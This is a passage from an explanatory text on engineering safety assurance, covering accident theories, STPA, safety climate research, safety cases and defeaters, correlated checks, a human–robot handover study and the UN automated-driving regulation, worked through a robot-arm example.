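Perrow's critics object mainly that complexity and tight coupling are hard to measure. If people decide that a system had these properties only after it has failed, the theory can be made to fit any accident without predicting it. Many disasters also have ordinary causes, such as a known hazard that managers did not fix. The theory is more useful as a reason to simplify a design than as a way to predict which designs will fail.

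### High-reliability organisations

At about the same time, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organisations that did dangerous work with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants. They found that people in these organisations trained constantly, treated small errors as warnings and checked each other's work. In an emergency, whoever knew most about the problem made the decisions, whatever their rank. Even a junior sailor could halt operations on a carrier's deck.

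This research suggests that factories should have a colleague present at risky tests, discuss near misses and thank operators who stop a robot arm, even for a false alarm. Uber, by contrast, had removed the second employee from its cars.

The main objection is that researchers who study only organisations with good safety records cannot tell whether less successful ones had the same habits. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) raised a related doubt, that a clean record may be partly due to luck. The American nuclear forces had never had an accidental nuclear detonation, but Sagan found a series of alarming near misses. Aircraft carriers also have large crews and money for continual training, which a start-up may lack.

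### STAMP and STPA

Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the Therac-25 investigation, treats safety as a problem of control. In her accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), accidents happen when the people and machines that control a process fail to keep it within safe limits, even if every part works as its designer intended. Each controller acts on a model of the situation, and a wrong model can produce a dangerous command. For example, Cruise's software made the car pull over because its model of the scene did not include a woman under the car.

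STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the hazard analysis that Leveson built on this idea. It has four steps:

1. The team lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. It draws the control structure, showing who or what gives commands and what information comes back. For the arm, this includes the program and brakes, and also the manager who approves updates.
3. It examines how each command could be unsafe.
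4. It looks for the circumstances that could make this happen, and writes requirements to prevent them.

For the arm's stop command, the third and fourth steps could produce this table:

| How the command is unsafe | What happens | A possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| The program does not give it | The arm keeps moving towards a worker | The detector misses someone crouching |
| Giving it causes harm | The arm stops and pins a hand against the bench | Nobody considered how to release a trapped person |
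| It comes too late | The arm brakes when the worker is already too close | Another feature delays the computer |
| It ends too soon | The arm restarts with someone beside it | Reset works without a check that the area is empty |

The analysis thus leads the team to fault D before anyone writes the update. It also identifies a hazard that the distance formula does not address, since a pinned worker needs the arm to move away. If the team asks the same questions about the manager's command "approve update", it will find that approval is unsafe when the manager has no current measurement of the reaction time.

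STPA's main weakness is that it produces no probabilities. It can reveal that the arm might restart too soon, but not how often this would happen, so engineers still need other methods to show that the arm meets PL d. The results also depend on who does the analysis and how much they know about the factory. Published comparisons usually count the hazards that different methods find. Finding more hazards is useful, but it does not show that the machines later injured fewer people.

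### Do these safeguards reduce accidents?

Researchers often measure safety climate, employees' shared view of how much priority safety gets in practice. They ask workers whether, for example, managers respond to reports or put deadlines first, then compare the answers with accident records. A correlation of 0 would mean the two are unrelated, and −1 would mean a better climate always goes with fewer accidents.

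Clarke's *The Relationship Between Safety Climate and Safety Performance* (2006), which combined earlier studies, put the correlation between safety climate and accidents at about −0.2. Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009), in *Workplace Safety*, found a correlation of about −0.4 when researchers averaged the answers of a whole work group, but one weaker than −0.2 for individuals' own views. If both measures follow a bell curve, a group with a better-than-average climate has a 56 percent chance of having fewer accidents than average at a correlation of −0.2, and a 63 percent chance at −0.4. Safety climate is therefore a useful warning sign across many workplaces but a poor basis for declaring any one of them safe.

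It is also unclear whether a poor safety climate causes injuries or injuries worsen the climate. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, found that past injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate better than the climate predicted later injuries. Workers may rate safety poorly because they have just seen a colleague hurt. Frightened employees may also under-report injuries, which makes a bad workplace look safe.

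The evidence on complete safety management systems is thinner. *The Effectiveness of Occupational Health and Safety Management System Interventions* (Robson et al., 2007), a review, found mostly favourable results but too few good studies to recommend for or against such systems. *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) estimates that certification to OHSAS 18001, a former international standard, reduced injuries and illnesses at American workplaces by about a fifth. However, the workplaces chose to seek certification, so some of the reduction may come from other safety improvements their managers were making at the same time.

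Most of this research counts common injuries such as cuts, falls and strains. A company could reduce these injuries with better gloves and cleaner floors while its change control still failed to catch fault D. For a rare failure like that, testing the safeguard directly makes more sense. The safety officer could submit a harmless-looking update that adds a known delay to a test arm, and see whether the reviewers measure the reaction time before approving the update.

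## The methods compared, and how they are combined

Planting a delay in an update tests only one safeguard against one fault. The table below compares all the methods on all four faults in the example arm. "Catches" means people who apply the method properly will find the fault. "May catch" means they will find it only if they try the right case or ask the right question. "Contains" means the arm stops even though the fault remains in the program.

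| Method | A: missing term in the formula | B: stopping time measured without a load | C: detector misses a crouching person | D: update adds 0.1 s of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Catches, if the person in the model walks during the reaction time | Misses, because it takes the braking rate as given | Misses, because nobody can define "a person" in pixels | May catch, if someone enters the new delay |
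| Testing | May catch, if someone walks in and the tester measures the gap | May catch, if the gripper holds the heaviest part | May catch, if the trials include crouching | Catches, if the team repeats the timing test after every update |
| Second developer or reviewer | May catch, if they do not share the misunderstanding | Misses, unless they ask what load the 0.3 s refers to | Misses, because no line of code shows the gap | May catch, if they know what else runs on that computer |
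| Interlock (scanner at 1.7 m) | Contains, whatever distance the program calculates | Contains, if whoever chose 1.7 m allowed for a loaded arm | Contains, because it does not use the detector | Contains, if its signal bypasses the updated software |
| Audit | May catch, if the assessor measures where braking starts | Catches, if the assessor traces the 0.3 s to its test report | May catch, if the assessor asks someone to crouch | Misses, unless the maker reports the update |
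| Organisational process | May catch, if a worker reports a near miss | May catch, if the hazard log records the payload | May catch, if a worker reports a near miss | Catches, if the change form asks what the update touches |

The scanner has the best row in the table, but it doesn't find faults. At 1.7 m it stops the arm before the program has to, so fault A could stay in the program for years and become dangerous when someone reuses the code in a cell without a scanner. The Therac-20's protective circuits hid the Tyler error in the same way. If the scanner trips only when the program has failed to slow the arm, every trip indicates a fault in the program.

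Almost every condition in the column for fault B requires somebody to think about the load. A team that forgets the load when using one method will probably forget it when using the others, so the methods are not independent chances of finding the fault.

The methods also differ in what they can show, what they cost, whose skill they depend on and how well their results hold after a software update.

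| Method | Strongest claim | Main cost | Whose skill matters most | After an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | The property holds in every case the model allows | Specialist time | Whoever writes the property and the assumptions | Someone must confirm that the model still fits |
| Testing | The failure rate is below a stated limit in the tested conditions | Rises steeply as the limit falls | Whoever chooses the cases | Old results count only for what the update left alone |
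| Second developer or reviewer | Someone else found no fault | A second person's time | Both people's | Someone must review the change |
| Interlock | The arm stops whatever the program does | Equipment, floor space and lost production | Whoever sets the distance | Still works if its signal path is unchanged |
| Audit | An outsider examined the evidence and accepted it | Fees and delay | The assessor's | May no longer apply, perhaps without anyone noticing |
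| Organisational process | The company looks for problems and acts on them | Staff time all year | Spread over many people | Designed for change, if staff follow it |

Every method depends on someone's skill, but some replace a large task with a smaller one that is easier to check. With the scanner, the smaller task is choosing a single distance.

### A small safety case for the arm

Engineers combine these different kinds of evidence in a safety case. They often draw it as a tree in a notation called Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, describe as the most widely used graphical form. A GSN diagram shows claims as rectangles, the arguments that connect them as parallelograms, and evidence as circles. Written out as text, a safety case for the arm with its scanner might read:

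- Claim 1: In automatic operation, nobody can touch the arm while it is moving.
  - Context: People are on foot, parts weigh up to 8 kg, and the arm moves at up to 1.0 m/s.
  - Argument: The scanner registers the person early enough, the arm stops in the distance available, and no update changes either fact.
  - Claim 1.1: The scanner registers anyone who comes within 1.7 m.
    - Evidence: Trials with people who walk, crouch and kneel on every side of the arm, and a certificate that the scanner meets PL d.
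  - Claim 1.2: A loaded arm needs no more than 1.61 m.
    - Evidence: Stopping times measured with 8 kg in the gripper, the longest being 0.5 s, and a proof of the distance formula.
    - Assumption: Nobody approaches faster than 1.6 m/s.
  - Claim 1.3: No update weakens claims 1.1 or 1.2.
    - Evidence: A wiring diagram showing that the scanner's signal bypasses the main computer, and a timing test after every update.

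The evidence for each of the three smaller claims is reasonable, but the three claims together do not establish claim 1. Somebody may already be standing beside the arm, rather than approaching from 1.7 m away, when an operator presses reset, and none of the three claims covers restarting. The case needs a fourth claim, that the arm cannot restart while anyone is inside the boundary, and evidence for it, such as a model checker's search of the restart logic. A reviewer who checked each piece of evidence but not the argument would miss this gap.

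Real safety cases are much larger. One for an air traffic control system may run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, according to Yu and colleagues. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite a survey that found keeping safety cases up to date to be mostly manual, costly and error-prone. They propose labelling each claim with the evidence it depends on and the cost of producing that evidence again. After a change, engineers sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, then decide which evidence to renew first.

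Their software can already rewrite part of a safety case when results from the model checker PRISM change. Engineers still have to link results from their other model checker by hand, and the stages for monitoring and updating a robot in service so far exist only as a design. For the arm, such a system would flag claim 1.2 after an update that affected the scanner's reaction time, but only if somebody had recorded that the claim depends on that time.

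### Why two checks can be worth little more than one

Claim 1.2 rests on two lines of evidence, a proof and a set of measurements. Suppose that a company has two ways of checking an arm for a dangerous fault, and that each misses the fault 10 percent of the time. The probability that both miss it is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has missed)

- If the checks are independent, the second still misses 10 percent of the time, and the result is 10% × 10% = 1%.
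- If both rely completely on the same assumption, the second always misses when the first does, and the result is 10% × 100% = 10%. The second check adds nothing.

Most pairs of checks are only partly independent. Suppose two checks each miss 10 percent of faults. In 5 percent of cases, a shared assumption is wrong and both checks miss the fault. In the other 95 percent, each misses it independently with a probability of about 5.3 percent. Together they miss 5% + 95% × 0.053², or about 5.3 percent of faults, which is more than five times the 1 percent they would miss if they were fully independent.

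A third check that relies on the same assumption lowers the miss rate only to 5.0 percent, because it doesn't help when the assumption is wrong. If the company instead halves the chance that the assumption is wrong, the original two checks together miss 2.8 percent. So if a proof and a simulation of the arm both take the stopping time of 0.3 s from the same test sheet, having a technician repeat the measurement with a loaded gripper adds more assurance than another simulation would.

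Eckhardt and Lee's model of separately written programs has the same structure, with difficult inputs in place of the shared assumption.

Bev Littlewood and David Wright analysed safety arguments with two "legs", one based on testing and the other on verification, in a 2007 paper on multi-legged arguments. They found that a second leg could increase confidence considerably, but that an entirely favourable second leg could sometimes reduce it. For example, if a simulated arm never fails in a million approaches, the team may start to doubt whether the simulator records failures, and so doubt everything else they have learned from it. Littlewood and Wright used an idealised example, so their analysis shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often.

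A company can rarely calculate how much its checks overlap, because it doesn't know how often its assumptions are wrong. But it can list the assumptions behind each line of evidence and look for any that appear more than once.

### A robot that hands over a table leg

In *An Assurance-based Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) applied three methods to one task and investigated every disagreement between the methods. In the task, BERT 2, a robot with a humanoid upper body, picks up a table leg, holds it out to a person, and lets go only if its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the leg, has a hand on it and is pulling gently. The researchers set success targets of 95 percent of handovers in a factory and 60 percent in a research laboratory.

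1. *Model checking.* They described the task in about 300 lines for PRISM and assumed that each sensor was right 95 percent of the time. PRISM calculated a success rate of almost exactly 100 percent.
2. *Simulation.* They ran the robot's real control software with a simulated body and person. Only 80 of 100 handovers succeeded, because the robot sometimes dropped the table leg. The PRISM model did not include dropping.
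3. *A check of the robot's grip.* To find out which result was closer to the truth, they had the real robot pick up and carry the leg 100 times. It dropped it three times, so the simulator was too pessimistic and the model too optimistic.
4. *Trials with people.* Ten volunteers practised and then did ten handovers each. Of these 100 handovers, 88 succeeded. The robot dropped the leg in two, failed to register a gentle pull in seven, and lost track of where the leg was in three.
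5. *Correcting the simulator.* The researchers gave the simulated robot and table leg more realistic physical properties, let the simulated person pull more gently and made the tracking system fail occasionally. In a new set of 500 simulations, 439 handovers succeeded, or 87.8 percent.
6. *Correcting the model.* They put the measured sensor failure rates into PRISM, but the answer was still almost 100 percent. The model let each sensor try again after a wrong reading, although the measured rates were for whole handovers.

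Once each sensor in the model got only one reading, the calculation could be done by hand. The pressure sensor worked in 92.9 percent of handovers and the tracking system in 96.9 percent, and multiplying the two gives 90.0 percent. The researchers then allowed for a 2 percent chance of dropping the leg and a 0.2 percent chance of a software crash, which they had seen once in the 500 simulations. This lowered the result to 88.0 percent, so the robot met the laboratory target but not the factory one.

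The researchers had adjusted the model and the simulator to match the same 100 trials, so the close agreement among the three final figures (88.0, 87.8 and 88.0 percent) does little to confirm them. The trials also leave considerable uncertainty, since 88 successes in 100 are consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 80 to 93 percent. Trials with new volunteers would have tested the corrected model and simulator better.

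The study is more convincing as evidence that different methods find different problems. Webster and colleagues also checked seven other requirements, and several of the problems showed up in only one or two of the methods:

| Problem | Model checking | Simulation | Trials with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot may close its hand when a person is too close | Found, with a probability of about 7% | No violation in 500 runs | No violation in the 25 trials with a result |
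| Control software crashes when the movement planner does not respond | Not in the original model | Found once in 500 runs | Did not occur |
| Robot moves too fast when it resets | Could not check, because the model had no speeds | Found in 63 of 500 runs | Found in 20 of 98 trials |
| Robot does not release the leg although the person is ready | Found, after the corrections | No violation in 446 runs | Found in 10 of 98 trials |

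The robot had no sensor for how close people were, and model checking with PRISM found the problem with the hand by searching the cases where this mattered. The crash was too rare to expect in 100 trials with people, but the software could not recover from it. Nobody knows whether it would happen on the real robot, because the simulation may have loaded the computer differently.

In the simulations, the program that checked the results counted a person as ready only if the robot's own sensors had registered the person as ready, so it could not detect cases in which the person was ready and the sensors were wrong. A test of the example arm would have the same flaw if it used the camera's detector to determine whether anyone was near the arm. The test would record no failures involving crouching people, because it would not count them as people.

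### Eleven systems compared

The handover robot is one of 11 case studies that Farrell and colleagues compare. Their overview lists simulation for eight of the systems and physical or laboratory tests for only four. The remaining problems often concern moving a system from one setting to another, such as from a simulated warehouse to a factory, or from an underwater vehicle's expected surroundings to real currents. For the handover robot, the open question is whether the same combination of methods can be applied to a less narrowly defined task.

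A group at the workshop behind the comparison also rated the case studies from 0 to 5 on ten characteristics, including risk, uncertainty, regulation and how quickly a person would have to take over. All the systems scored 4 or 5 for risk and 2 or 3 for change in their surroundings, but they differed widely in regulation and take-over time. The group suggested rating verification methods on the same scales, so that engineers could match methods to a system's demands. This would help engineers make a first selection, but the group describes its ratings as subjective, and engineers could not work out from a risk score which faults to look for.

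Farrell and colleagues distinguish two ways of combining methods. Engineers can apply several methods to the same part, as Webster and colleagues did, or use a different method for each part and connect the results. In the second approach, each part comes with a guarantee that holds as long as its assumptions do. For example, measurements could show that the arm's brakes stop it within 0.5 s if the load is at most 8 kg. A proof could then show that the boundary program sends the stop signal early enough, assuming that stopping time.

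With this approach, engineers don't have to verify the whole machine with one method, but the connections between the parts become critical. Fault B is a failure at such a connection, because the measured guarantee was for an empty gripper and the boundary program needed one for a load of 8 kg. Farrell and colleagues ask whether engineers who use different methods can be sure they are checking the same property, and they regard how to calculate overall confidence as an unsolved problem.

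### Do safety cases encourage wishful thinking?

Nancy Leveson objects that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. A team asked to argue that a machine is safe will naturally collect reasons for thinking so and may explain away signs of danger. The Nimrod safety case is a clear example, since its authors and reviewers assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Leveson would rather have analysts look for ways the machine could cause harm, as they do in STPA.

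Defenders reply that people are also biased when they don't write their reasoning down, and that a written argument at least gives critics something specific to attack. The GSN standard now lets authors include the attacks in the diagram. Yu and colleagues describe two kinds of these "defeaters". A rebutting defeater is a counter-argument with its own support, while an undercutting defeater is a further fact that weakens the existing argument. For claim 1.2, that a loaded arm needs no more than 1.61 m, the team could record:

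- *Rebutting:* A technician in another factory timed a loaded stop at 0.6 s, so the arm needs more than 1.61 m.
- *Undercutting:* The technician who measured 0.5 s used a new arm, and brakes wear, so the result may not hold after two years.

The team then has to answer each defeater or mark it as unresolved. It could answer the second by repeating the measurement every six months and taking the arm out of service if a stop took longer than 0.5 s.

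Recording defeaters is a good reply to part of Leveson's objection, because it makes looking for weaknesses a normal step in writing the case. But a team that writes its own defeaters can choose ones that are easy to answer, and it will miss any weakness it hasn't thought of. A team that forgot about the load when it measured the stopping time would probably forget it again when writing defeaters. Defeaters are therefore most valuable when someone outside the team writes them.

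According to Yu and colleagues, outside reviewers usually know much less about the machine than the argument's writers assume, and may spend so long piecing the argument together that they comment mainly on its presentation. Yu and colleagues gave the same task to four AI models from 2024 and 2025. The models found some real weaknesses, but they also reported problems that did not exist and gave advice too general to use, so the researchers concluded that human reviewers were still necessary. Newer models may do better. The researchers scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness but did not measure what share of planted faults the models found, which would matter more for the arm.

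Accident figures can't settle the dispute between Leveson and her critics over safety cases, because companies that write them differ in many other ways from companies that don't. Her objection is strongest when the people writing a safety case expect it to be approved and nobody has the job of proving them wrong.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

The largest attempt to require several kinds of evidence at once is a new set of UN rules for self-driving vehicles. A UN forum on vehicle standards adopted them in Geneva on 24 June 2026, in separate votes under two international agreements. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that countries in the 1958 agreement will accept each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China supported the same rules under a 1998 agreement, which does not require mutual acceptance.

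The rules for the 1958 group, UN Regulation No. 185, were not yet in force in early December 2026. According to a United Nations notice (2026), the Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July, and it will count as adopted unless countries object within six months of the notice. Officials expected it to take effect in January 2027.

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* sets out the main parts of the January 2026 draft. Each can reveal problems that the others might miss:

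| Part | What the manufacturer must do | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Open its safety management system, from development to use on the road, to auditors | A change procedure that never asks about delays |
| Simulation | Show that its simulation tools are credible | Rare combinations of events |
| Track tests | Demonstrate the vehicle's behaviour in staged situations | Brakes that are weaker than the simulation assumes |
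| Road tests | Demonstrate it in real traffic | Situations nobody thought to stage |
| Safety case | Connect its claims and evidence in a structured argument | A claim that no test supports |
| In-service monitoring | Report critical and significant events | A fault that arrives with an update |

The vehicle must also record safety-related data, and UN News (2026) reports that it must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to minutes published by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. This approach suits a technology that changes quickly and must handle more situations than any list of tests could contain. But it relies more on the judgement of the authority that reads the safety case, so Leveson's objection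 also applies.

Simulation tools are required to be credible because many simulated tests can rely on the same wrong assumption. If the simulated brakes are too strong, for example, the error affects millions of simulated miles. Track tests can expose it by comparing the simulated stopping distance with a real one, but only if the test vehicle carries the same load of passengers and luggage as vehicles in service will.

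Most of the evidence still comes from the manufacturer, which designs the vehicle, runs the simulator, writes the safety case and reports what happens afterwards. A company could leave out damaging facts, as Cruise did, although an authority that examined the recorded data could discover the omission. GlobalAutoRegs also lists guidance on confirmatory tests, which let the authority check some results itself, and on the thresholds for reporting critical events.

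Mutual recognition makes the quality of these checks more important, because the other countries in the 1958 agreement will admit an approved vehicle without examining its safety case themselves. If the first authority to approve the vehicle accepts a weak case, there may be no second check on the approved design.
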